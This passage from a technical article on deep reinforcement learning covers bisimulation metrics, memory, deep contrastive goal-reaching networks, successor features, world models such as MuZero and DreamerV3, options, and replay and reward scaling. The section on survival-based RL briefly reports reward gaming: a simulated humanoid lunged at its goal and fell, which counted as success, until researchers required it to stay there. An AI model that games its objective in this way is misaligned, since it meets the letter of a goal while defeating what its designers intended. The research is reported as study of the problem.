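where x′ and y′ are the situations that follow. Two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper are at distance 0. If one room pays 1, another pays 0, and both lead to the same place, they are at distance 1. With γ = 0.9, two corridors that pay nothing and lead to those rooms are at distance 0.9. The loss is the squared gap between d(x, y) and the distance between the two representations. Researchers call exact versions of this distance *bisimulation metrics*.

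There is only weak evidence that agents benefit from learning a bisimulation metric, although in theory an exact one removes all irrelevant detail. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods for learning such metrics in 370 task configurations, with distractions such as noise and moving backgrounds. Training the encoder with the distance loss alone made it only marginally better at filtering out distractions. On tasks without images, the best method succeeded mostly because it used self-prediction and normalised its features. A standard actor-critic agent with no special representation loss performed surprisingly well in comparison. Learning these distances also doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards. Until the agent finds a reward, all the observed reward differences are 0, so the loss encourages it to merge every situation.

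### Remembering what is out of sight

No encoder can recover information that the current observation doesn't contain. A single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. DQN therefore took the last four frames as input, a simple form of memory, but it couldn't use anything that happened earlier.

Suppose a door starts unlocked, and its lock clicks each time someone locks or unlocks it. The agent hears seven clicks during 1,000 steps of work elsewhere and then has to choose between the door and a long detour. The door looks the same locked or unlocked, and the last four observations don't help. But the agent only needs to remember whether it has heard an odd or even number of clicks, which takes one bit.

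A *recurrent network* keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it at every step from the old memory and the new observation. Here it would flip one number at each click, and the memory would stay the same size however long the agent worked. Learning to do this is hard because training has to trace an error at the door back through hundreds of updates to the clicks. If the training signal shrinks by 10% per step, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. The LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, has gates that let information and training signals pass through many steps with less loss. UNREAL used an LSTM, and so did the agents that Ni and colleagues tested in the grid worlds.

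A transformer can keep past observations in its input window and use attention scores to retrieve information directly from a click 900 steps ago. It cannot use observations outside that window. In the standard design, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length, so a window of 1,000 steps needs up to a million comparisons.

Neither design is always better. In 2023 Steven Morad and colleagues compared 13 kinds of memory on a large set of partially observed tasks, and the GRU, a simple recurrent network, did best overall. In the same year, Tianwei Ni and others found that transformers could help agents remember observations from 1,500 steps earlier. But transformers didn't make the agents better at *credit assignment*, which here means working out which of their earlier actions had caused a much later reward. A longer window helps with memory but doesn't solve this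 separate problem.

### Networks with a thousand layers

Wang and colleagues provide the most striking evidence for self-supervision in reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid to reach goals that the program specified, without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward. Given a situation and an action, the network learns to identify which of several situations the agent reached later in the same run, where the others come from different runs. The loss has the same form as CURL's. The policy then learns to choose actions whose representation is close to the goal's. Every run supplies many examples for matching, even if the agent never reaches its goal.

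Earlier agents of this kind used about four layers. Wang and colleagues increased this to 64, using the residual connections and layer normalisation that had already helped large critics. Each score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant in the "Big Maze" | 61 | 441 |
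| Ant in the "Hardest Maze" | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid without a maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in the "Big Maze" | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows about a thousandfold improvement, but mainly because the smaller network almost never succeeded. The humanoid's behaviour also changed with depth. With 4 layers it fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. In a U-shaped maze, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall. Performance in the maze continued to improve with 1,024 layers in the critic and 512 in the actor. Training took about 134 hours, compared with 3 hours for 4 layers.

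Greater depth seems to have improved the representation itself. In one ant maze, the 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer network's values followed the path through the maze. To separate this effect from better exploration, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when another deep network had collected the experience, but both did badly when a shallow network had collected it.

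A 1,000-layer network repeats the same few lines of code, so this result supports the hope that a short program could be enough. But the observations in these tasks were lists of 17 to 268 numbers instead of images, and the designers specified which of those numbers defined a goal. Extra depth didn't help standard TD-based agents. It also gave little benefit when agents learned from a fixed dataset, and performance dropped sharply on two of three such tasks.

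Later papers suggest that much of the depth made up for other weaknesses. *ANCRe* (2026) changed the connections between layers, and its 16-layer network matched or beat a 64-layer one. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trained the network on sequences of three actions, after which 2 layers did about as well as 16 in the ant's Hardest Maze. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) added a one-bit signal for failure, and its 8-layer agent matched or beat Wang and colleagues' 64-layer agent on every task in its depth comparison. Performance still improved with depth after this change, up to 256 layers in one humanoid maze.

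One weakness of the contrastive loss is that it pushes apart the representations of all unmatched situations, even very similar ones. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) instead trained the critic to predict when the agent would reach its goal. Its 32-layer agent clearly beat the 64-layer contrastive agent in 7 of 12 environments. In a maze with four times the usual dimensions, it succeeded over 80% of the time, while the contrastive agent succeeded less than 30% of the time. However, the new objective needed a correction because the humanoid at first learned to lunge at the goal and fall over, which counted as reaching it. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues had to require it to stay at the goal for several steps, and they chose the number of steps separately for different tasks.

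### One representation for many rewards

An ordinary Q-function combines what will happen with how much the agent values it, so a new reward means learning again. *Successor features* separate the two. The designer or a network first describes each step by a few features, such as whether the agent picked up an apple or a coin. The agent then learns ψ(s,a), the discounted total of each feature that it expects after taking action a in state s. It can use the ordinary TD rule with the features in place of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then

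Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

Suppose going left leads to 3 apples and no coins, after discounting, and going right leads to 1 apple and 2 coins. If apples are worth 1 point each and coins are worth nothing, left scores 3 and right scores 1. If coins become worth 2 points each, left scores 3 and right scores 5. The agent can switch to going right without any new experience.

The catch is that ψ assumes the agent will follow a particular policy after its first action. If that policy always heads for apples, ψ will underestimate how many coins the agent could collect. *Forward-backward representations*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, address this by learning a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers z. One network, F(s,a,z), describes where the agent will go, and another, B(s′), describes each place it could visit. Their product F · B estimates how often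 the agent will visit s′, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying by the reward in each place and adding up gives

Q(s,a) = Σ F(s,a,z) · B(s′) r(s′) = F(s,a,z) · z, where z = Σ B(s′) r(s′)

For a new reward, the agent calculates a list of numbers, z, from stored examples and follows the matching policy. This is called *zero-shot reinforcement learning* because the agent doesn't practise the new task. The agent can't handle every possible reward, since two rewards that give the same z also give the same behaviour. If z has only 50 numbers, it leaves out a lot about a complicated world.

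The method also depends heavily on its data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward agents predicted higher values as their datasets became smaller and less varied, even though the resulting policies earned little. When he removed every leftward move from a maze dataset, the standard agent overestimated the value of the missing moves and failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowered the values of actions missing from the data reached both. Noisy observations caused further failures because the agent could misidentify its state, the task or both, so Jeen added memory. The learned representations also didn't give agents a useful head start on a better dataset, since after 250,000 further updates they did no better than agents trained on it from scratch.

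The results are more impressive with enough good data. Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta applied a forward-backward method to train a simulated humanoid that can copy movements, take up requested poses and pursue new rewards without further training. They used a large collection of recorded human movements to steer the agent towards useful behaviour.

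## World models, planning and longer actions

A value function estimates how much reward an action will lead to, but it doesn't describe what will happen. A world model predicts the next situation and reward, so the agent can test actions without taking them.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner usually returns to its dock through the kitchen, and someone closes the kitchen door. The robot's Q-values are still highest for the kitchen route from every room. If it uses only Q-learning, it has to drive up to the door and then make many more trips before the lower value spreads back to the other rooms. A robot with a world model can correct one prediction about the doorway and find the route through the hall before it moves again.

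Agents use world models in two main ways. Some search through possible futures before each action. Others train their policy and value function on experience the model generates, as Sutton's Dyna did in the early 1990s.

### How prediction errors grow

To look further ahead, an agent feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. Researchers call the resulting sequence a *rollout*. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no errors. The chance is 86% for 15 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000 steps.

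Some errors are harmless, like the wrong colour for a wall, but others grow. If an error of 1 mm in a robot's position grows by 10% per step, it is about 4 mm after 15 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

Planning makes this worse because the agent looks for the plan with the best predicted result. If it compares 1,000 plans and the model greatly overrates 10 of them, the agent will probably choose one of those 10. Q-learning overestimates values for the same reason.

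Short rollouts limit the damage from model errors. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced MBPO, which starts each rollout from a real state in the replay buffer, predicts a few steps, and gives them to an ordinary actor-critic agent as extra training data. In a 1,000-step task, five-step rollouts can start anywhere along the agent's path, so they cover the whole task while staying within five steps of a real state. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there are often 5 to 20 imagined steps for every real one once the model is good enough, but the agent still needs real steps to limit the model's bias.

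MBPO's model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on these worked less well than training on shorter ones. With short rollouts, a simulated hopping robot's returns in the model closely matched its returns in the simulator, so the policy probably wasn't exploiting the model's mistakes. A 2024 overview, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a later version of MBPO that adjusts each rollout's length to the model's uncertainty. It also describes models that predict a whole stretch of behaviour at once, which avoids feeding predictions back into the model.

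A short rollout says nothing about later rewards, so the agent adds a value estimate at the end. After H imagined steps, the estimated return is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H V(s_H)

The agent uses its model to predict the near future and its value function to estimate the rewards after that. It can also predict its own future representations instead of future images. These *latent* predictions take less compute and, as in self-predictive learning, can leave out irrelevant detail.

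### AlphaZero and MuZero

Chess and Go programs don't have to learn a model, because the rules of the game already are one. AlphaZero used the rules to run hundreds of simulated continuations before each move. In each simulation, it repeatedly chose the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability that a neural network gave the move when it first evaluated the position. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, n is the number of those that chose this move, and c is a constant that controls exploration.

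Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After 100 simulations, A averages 0.5 over 81 tries, and B averages 0.6 over 19. With c = 1, A scores 0.5 + 0.8 × 10/82 ≈ 0.60 and B scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 10/20 = 0.70, so the next simulation tries B. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program includes this estimate in the averages along the path.

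The network then learned to predict how often the search had chosen each move, and who won. Search improved on the network's initial predictions, and the improved network made the next search better. The network also made the search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it played against.

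DeepMind removed some human knowledge with each new program.

| Program | What DeepMind removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Hand-written rules for judging positions | Human games, some hand-made features, the rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made features | The rules and symmetries of Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetries of Go | The rules of Go, chess and shogi |
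| MuZero (2019) | The rules inside the search | The legal moves at each turn, and a real game to practise on |

A Go position has the same value after a rotation or reflection, so these symmetries can turn each position into eight training examples. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero was slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero even though it did not use them. It credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a game program could be both general and strong.

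MuZero kept AlphaZero's search but replaced the rules with a learned model. One network turns the board or the Atari screen into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the value and the best moves. All three learn together from real games, and the hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) says the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi and achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari.

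Even MuZero relied on convenient features of games. It could restart a game exactly and lose millions of times without doing any damage. In board games, it played against itself, so its opponent was always evenly matched. It also chose from a fixed list of actions. A robot learning to cook can't unbreak an egg to try again, and it has infinitely many possible movements, such as turning its wrist by 3.7 degrees.

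### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is probably the best evidence that one learning program with a world model can handle many kinds of task. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the program in *Nature*. Its world model has several parts:

- An encoder turns the current image or sensor readings into a representation.
- A recurrent network updates a memory from the previous memory, representation and action.
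- A dynamics predictor uses only the memory to predict what the encoder will output.
- Two smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.
- A decoder reconstructs the image from the memory and the representation.

These parts learn together from stored experience. The program trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's output. It also trains the encoder to be easier to predict, but gives this loss a tenth of the weight. Both losses switch off once the mismatch falls below about 1.44 bits, which helps keep the representation from collapsing. The decoder also helps, because it can't reconstruct an image from an empty representation.

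DreamerV3 learns its behaviour inside its world model. Starting from a real situation in the replay buffer, the actor and the world model generate about 15 imagined steps. The critic learns to predict returns by classification, and the actor is trained with the policy gradient. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, the effective horizon is 333 steps. If every step earned a reward of 1, the imagined steps would supply about 4% of the return, and the critic's estimate at the end would supply the rest. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor without searching.

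Much of the design keeps numbers within a workable range. For example, the program replaces a sensor reading x with sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. It also divides the actor's returns by their typical range, but never by less than 1, because a smaller divisor would amplify noise when rewards are rare.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. It beat PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, in every group, and usually matched or beat methods that experts had tuned for that group. On Atari it outperformed MuZero with a fraction of the computation. In the 3D mazes it did better than two earlier agents that had used ten times as much data. One exception was a test with only two hours of play per Atari game, where EfficientZero, a more complicated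 agent, scored higher.

The settings were not exactly the same for every task. The researchers chose how often to reuse each piece of experience to suit each group's data budget. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists reuse ratios from 32 to 1,024. The researchers also used a smaller network for the robots, which saved time without hurting performance. More importantly, the agent started from scratch on every task, so the results show that the learning program is general, but no single trained agent could do all 150 tasks.

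DreamerV3's best-known test was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The player has to collect wood, craft a series of tools and dig deep underground in a new random world each time. All ten DreamerV3 runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples. Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor. PPO and two other agents found no diamonds.

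DreamerV3 was still unreliable at the end of training. Hafner and colleagues reported in 2023 that it got a diamond in Minecraft in 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that DreamerV3's recurrent network may not remember enough for such a long task.

People also made the task easier. The agent could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster than usual. The agent also received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond. These rewards probably mattered a great deal, because at 20 actions per second, a diamond 20 minutes away is 24,000 steps away, and with γ = 0.997 its reward is discounted to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its full value. The agent therefore worked towards the next item on a list that people had written.

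Hafner and colleagues also removed parts of the program one at a time and retrained it on 14 tasks. Every stabilising technique helped on average. The treatment of the encoder and dynamics losses helped most, followed by rescaling the returns and learning values by classification. But each technique was essential for only some tasks, so tests on a few games might have made several of them seem unnecessary.

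Another test blocked different training signals from shaping DreamerV3's representation. Its performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing observations, and much less on those from predicting rewards and values. MuZero learned its hidden states without reconstruction, so a good model doesn't always need it. Larger versions of DreamerV3, up to 400 million weights, scored higher and needed less experience.

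### Dreamer 4 and newer world models

DreamerV3 had to play Minecraft for 100 million steps, and that much trial and error would be slow and dangerous for a real robot. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, so the agent didn't interact with the game until the final test.

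A transformer with about 2 billion weights first learned to predict video from past frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 small tasks and to predict when each task was complete. Finally, it practised these tasks by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions.

The model generates each frame by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in four steps. To stop small mistakes from building up, Hafner and colleagues had the network predict the clean frame directly. They also added a little noise to the past frames the model works from when it generates video, which made it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

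The table gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each agent obtained an item. The second agent started from Gemma 3, a model that Google had pretrained on text and images.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with the world model, no task instructions | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Imitation with Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Imitation with the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
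| Dreamer 4 (the same, plus practice in imagination) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items, although Dreamer 4 obtained only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes. This result isn't directly comparable to DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as much time per episode but had to craft items with an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

The task instructions made an even larger difference. During the test, the agent received each small task, such as mining logs or crafting planks, from a fixed list of 25 steps. Without these instructions, the imitation agent's success rate for the iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. People had broken the problem into these steps, and Hafner and colleagues leave the problem of having agents find such goals themselves to future work.

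Dreamer 4's world model was much better than earlier ones. Human players could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best competing model. But its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

The model also needed few recordings of the players' actions. When trained with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions 85% to 100% as well as when trained with actions for all the hours, depending on the measure. World models might therefore learn mostly from ordinary internet videos, which don't come with recorded actions. The agent would then depend even more on data that people supply.

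Some newer world models for robots, such as TesserAct and Aether, predict explicit 3D scenes as they change over time. *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, contrasts them with Dreamer, which uses hidden representations. Engineers can check a predicted scene for mistakes more easily than a list of hidden numbers. Danijar Hafner has left Google DeepMind and now runs Embo, which is developing general-purpose robots.

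### Options

Dreamer 4's 25 steps show why agents need units of behaviour longer than a single time step. At 20 actions per second, with only two choices each time, there are about 10³⁰ possible plans for the next five seconds. A planner that chooses among 10 behaviours, each lasting about a minute, has only 100,000 plans to compare for the next five minutes.

Choosing actions one step at a time also makes it hard to discover useful behaviour. Breaking a block in Minecraft can mean holding a button for hundreds of steps. A policy that holds the button with a probability of 95% at each step will manage 200 steps in a row about once in 28,500 attempts. This is why the DreamerV3 experiments used a version of Minecraft in which blocks break faster.

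An *option* is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door and stop there". The agent can learn a model of the whole option, which predicts where it will end, how long it will take, and how much discounted reward R the agent will collect on the way. If option o takes k steps and ends in s′, its value is

Q(s,o) = R + γ^k V(s′)

In the three-cell corridor, the option "keep going right until the episode ends" has R = 0.81 from cell 1, so one prediction replaces three. Option models also reduce the build-up of errors. If five options cover 100 steps and each prediction is 99% reliable, the plan has a 95% chance of having no errors, compared with 37% for 100 single-step predictions. This only works if the agent learns each option's model well enough, which may be harder than learning to predict one step.

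Poorly chosen options can make planning worse. Suppose the shortest way to a door leads through a puddle, where the agent loses 5 points. An option trained only to reach the door will go through the puddle, and a planner that uses it will lose the 5 points every time. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Sutton co-wrote, instead trains each option on the ordinary rewards plus a bonus for reaching its goal. With a bonus of 2, the agent will walk around the puddle if the detour loses few points, and won't go to the door at all if the puddle is the only way and nothing valuable lies beyond the door.

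The agent can also set itself goals it can't reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most planning agents that generate their own target situations accept them without checking whether they can be reached. He added a network that learns to reject impossible targets, which substantially improved several kinds of agent. A planner with longer actions makes fewer predictions, but it needs another component to check them.

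### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton's proposal for a complete agent, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), makes creating options part of learning. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's abstract of one of his talks, lists three special features: every component learns continually, each weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating abstractions through a five-step process.

Sutton illustrates this with a video of a baby playing with toys. The baby hears a sound, tries to make it happen again and moves on to another toy. The examples in the table are adapted from this idea.

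| Step | Example | Can current methods do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Construct a feature | Notice that a toy is rattling | Not reliably; there are many ideas but no established general algorithm |
| 2. Pose a subtask | Make it rattle again | Yes, once the agent has a suitable feature |
| 3. Learn an option | Learn to shake the toy | Yes in small worlds; less reliably with networks that must keep learning |
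| 4. Learn the option's model | Predict that shaking takes two seconds and makes a noise | The same as for step 3 |
| 5. Plan with the model | Shake the toy to attract a parent | Yes in small worlds, if the earlier steps have worked |

Following the plan from step 5 can bring the agent into new situations, which can give it new features and restart the cycle. In principle, the agent could build up from rattling a toy to playing the drums without a person listing the subtasks. The agent also has to rank its features and discard the useless ones, since each new feature could otherwise create another option and another model to learn.

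There is little experimental evidence for the whole cycle. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks* tested the steps from subtasks to planning in small grid worlds with two and four rooms, including some where actions had random effects. Its options helped planning more than the alternatives did. But the agent finished each step before starting the next, and the paper describes running them all at once as a natural next step. It also leaves open how planning results should influence which features the agent builds.

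In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said he couldn't yet show large-scale examples of OaK. He gave the lack of reliable continual learning as the main reason, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Networks that learn for a long time can forget old skills or lose their ability to learn new ones, and in OaK these problems would affect every component.

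Sutton still thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent could fit on "something like five pages of code". At 50 lines per page, that is 250 lines, far fewer than Carmack's tens of thousands but about 25 times as many as Q-learning. He doesn't expect the ten-line rule to be enough. An OaK agent has to learn values, build and rank features, set itself subtasks, solve them, model the results, plan, and discard what it doesn't need, all at once. The program is short because none of these parts contains knowledge about a particular world. His estimate will be hard to check until someone finds a working algorithm for the first step.

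## Data handling: storing, reusing and rescaling experience

Neural networks learn best from a large, fixed set of examples in random order. In an agent's own experience, however, consecutive camera images are nearly identical, the mix of situations shifts whenever the policy changes, and every new example requires a step in the environment.

Suppose a network can't yet tell two rooms apart and uses a single weight to estimate the value of both. The true value is 1 in one room and 0 in the other, and the agent alternates between them, spending 50 steps in each. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate swings between about 0.995 and 0.005, so it is almost completely wrong each time the agent enters a room. If the same examples arrived in random order, the estimate would mostly stay between 0.3 and 0.7, near the best single estimate of 0.5.

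### Replay buffers and parallel environments

A replay buffer stores the agent's experience so that the agent can train on random samples of it. After each step, the agent adds a transition, which records the state, action, reward, next state and whether the episode ended. New transitions overwrite the oldest. DQN kept its latest million transitions and trained on 32 of them after every fourth step, so it used each one about eight times. When DeepMind removed the buffer but kept the target network, the score on Breakout fell from about 317 to 10.

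DQN's replay buffer of a million frames takes up about 7 gigabytes. Most of the stored actions come from older policies, so the data are off-policy, which is one part of the deadly triad.

*Prioritised replay*, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, draws surprising transitions more often. In its simplest form, the probability of drawing transition i depends on the size of its TD error δ:

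P(i) = |δᵢ| / Σ |δⱼ|

An agent can replay stored transitions with probability proportional to their prediction error. If one transition in 1,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have errors of 0.01, the agent draws the high-error transition about 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. To compensate, it can multiply each update by 1/(1,000 × P(i)), where P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i. This shrinks updates for the high-error transition about 91-fold, so the average update is the same as with uniform sampling, but the agent learns from that transition in many small steps instead of a few large ones. The method has a weakness with random rewards. A reward that depends on a coin toss always produces a large error, so the agent keeps replaying something it can't learn to predict. Designers still use the method, for example in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning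 for Visual Continuous Control* (2026).

Running many copies of the environment at once also gives varied data. If 1,000 simulated robots are in different places, one step from each makes a varied batch, which the agent can discard after training on it. PPO and PQN work this way. Because the data come from the current policy or a very recent one, they cause fewer off-policy problems. But running 1,000 copies for an hour uses about 42 days of experience.

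### Multi-step returns and importance weights

With one-step updates, the effect of a reward moves back only one state at a time. In the three-cell corridor, the reward didn't affect the entry for cell 1 until the third episode. A *multi-step return* adds up n real rewards before bootstrapping from a value estimate, much as a planning agent does with imagined rewards. With n = 3, the target for cell 1 is already 0.81 in the first episode.

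Longer returns cause errors when the data are old. Suppose the agent once opened a door and then, while exploring at random, stepped into a pit and lost 10 points. A two-step return includes that loss in the value of opening the door, even if the current policy would avoid the pit. One-step Q-learning avoids this error because it uses only the reward for opening the door and then assumes the agent takes the best next action.

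*Importance weights* correct for the difference between the old policy, b, and the current one, π. The agent multiplies each stored stretch of experience by

w = product of π(a|s) / b(a|s) over the actions in the stretch

Suppose the old policy went left or right with equal probability, and the current one goes right 90% of the time. Each step to the right multiplies a stretch's weight by 1.8, and each step to the left multiplies it by 0.2. Over ten steps, a stretch with five moves each way gets a weight of 0.006, while one with ten moves to the right gets 357. The weights average 1, so the estimate is correct on average, but their variance is about 140. An estimate from 1,000 stored stretches is roughly as precise as one from seven fresh ones.

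Most practical methods accept some error to reduce this variance. Retrace (2016) caps each factor at 1, so no stretch can get an enormous weight. PPO reuses each batch a few times and stops pushing an action's probability further once it has changed by more than about 20%. Many Atari agents use no importance weights and keep n small instead.

### Raising the replay ratio

The *replay ratio* is the number of updates an agent makes per step in the environment. DQN used a ratio of 0.25. A higher ratio lets an agent learn more from each step, which is useful when experience is scarce and computation is plentiful, but raising it beyond a certain point makes most agents worse.

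One reason is that the network fits its earliest experience too closely and then struggles to learn from later data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, that heavy reuse can make a few weights grow very large while most barely change.

They describe a feedback loop that can affect any positive reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for firing. The next frame looks almost the same, so the update also raises the value of firing there. Firing now has the highest value in the next frame, which raises the target for the original frame. If the agent replays this transition repeatedly, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, even if the agent can earn the point only once. In the Atari game Alien, Chen and colleagues found that the network's highest-valued next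 action was unusually often the action just taken.

Periodically resetting part of the network to random weights is a surprisingly effective remedy. The agent loses much of what it has learned, but it can relearn quickly from the experience still in the buffer. Resets seem to restore the network's ability to learn, which agents also need when their environment changes. Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues used resets to raise the replay ratio to 16 without hurting performance.

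### Learning Atari in two hours

The *Atari 100k* test gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so the agent gets about 111 minutes of play per game, close to the two hours of practice the human tester had. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches the human tester. Researchers often report the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

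The BBF agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reached 1.045 without a world model, making eight updates per step. Every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play, it resets its final layers completely and moves its image-processing layers halfway towards random weights. After each reset, n starts at 10 and falls to 3 over the next 10,000 updates, because theory suggests that learning from long returns is faster at first but ends up less accurate. The agent also gradually raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997, which gives more weight to distant rewards.

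BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times as wide as in the original design. When Schwarzer and colleagues only enlarged the network of the agent BBF was based on, its performance collapsed. BBF needed resets, a penalty on large weights and a target network to benefit from the extra size. Removing its self-prediction loss also lowered the score substantially. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that such losses add little when an agent already trains on shifted images. The two groups tested different agents and losses, so both results may be correct.

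Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 29 games they hadn't used to design it, with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. Across all 55 games, BBF scored about as well after two hours of play as DQN did after 256 hours.

But BBF is "human-level" only on average. It beat the human in 12 of the 26 games. In Breakout it scored 371 to the human's 31, while in Seaquest it scored 1,233 to the human's 42,055. EfficientZero, which searches with a learned model, had already reached 1.020 in 2021 and beat the human in 14 games, though it needed much more computation.

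Progress on this test has been modest since then. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2 (2024) the best agent. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71 for its agent, which learns inside a world model. These scores are better than DreamerV3's but below BBF's 2.25 and 0.92. *MINT* (2026), a method for finding better places to cut off multi-step returns, also scored below BBF.

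Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made the clearest improvement on BBF itself in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. They trained five copies of BBF, each with its own buffer, and averaged their value estimates. At two updates per step, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96. Averaging reduces random errors in the targets, which also let them remove the target network and double Q-learning. A single network of about the same total size scored only 0.72. The five copies needed about eight times as much computation as one, and the researchers didn't have enough computation to test them at eight updates per step, the ratio at which BBF scored 1.045.

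### Rescaling rewards, observations and advantages

If a value estimate is 0, a reward of 1,000 produces a TD error and a gradient 1,000 times as large as a reward of 1 does. This does no harm in a table, because the table's value entry has 1,000 times as far to move. In a network, the same error also changes the weights in earlier layers, and the output depends on the weights of successive layers multiplied together.

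Take a network with two weights, both equal to 1, that outputs their product. If the target is 2, the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise to 1.1 and the output becomes 1.21. If the target is 1,001, the error is 1,000, so both weights jump to 101 and the output becomes 10,201. The next update takes it past 8 billion. A smaller step size would prevent this, but then the network would learn very slowly from rewards of 1.

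DQN's designers avoided the problem by clipping every positive reward to +1 and every negative one to −1, and many Atari agents still do this. The same step size then works for many games, but the agent treats rewards of 1 and 1,000 as equal, so it prefers two rewards of 1 to a single reward of 1,000. Applying a logarithm like DreamerV3's to the rewards preserves their order but still changes the agent's preferences. Two rewards of 100 would become 4.6 each, or 9.2 in total, which is more than the 6.9 for a single reward of 1,000.

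Dividing all rewards by the same number doesn't change which policy is best. Agents often divide by a running estimate of how much returns vary, so the designer doesn't have to choose the number. However, if one game contains rewards of both 1 and 1,000, dividing by 1,000 shrinks the smaller ones to 0.001, which may be too small to have much effect on what the network learns.

Observations cause similar problems. A robot might measure its position in millimetres and its joint angles in radians, so one input ranges over thousands and another over about 6. The usual solution is to subtract each input's running average and divide by its standard deviation. A position of 700 mm becomes 2 if the average is 500 mm and the standard deviation is 100 mm. These statistics change during training, so the same position can produce a different input later.

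Policy-gradient methods also rescale the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted. PPO implementations usually subtract the average advantage in a batch and divide by the standard deviation. Advantages of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, but so do advantages of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006, even if those differences are only noise. DreamerV3's minimum divisor avoids this problem.

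### Learning without stored data

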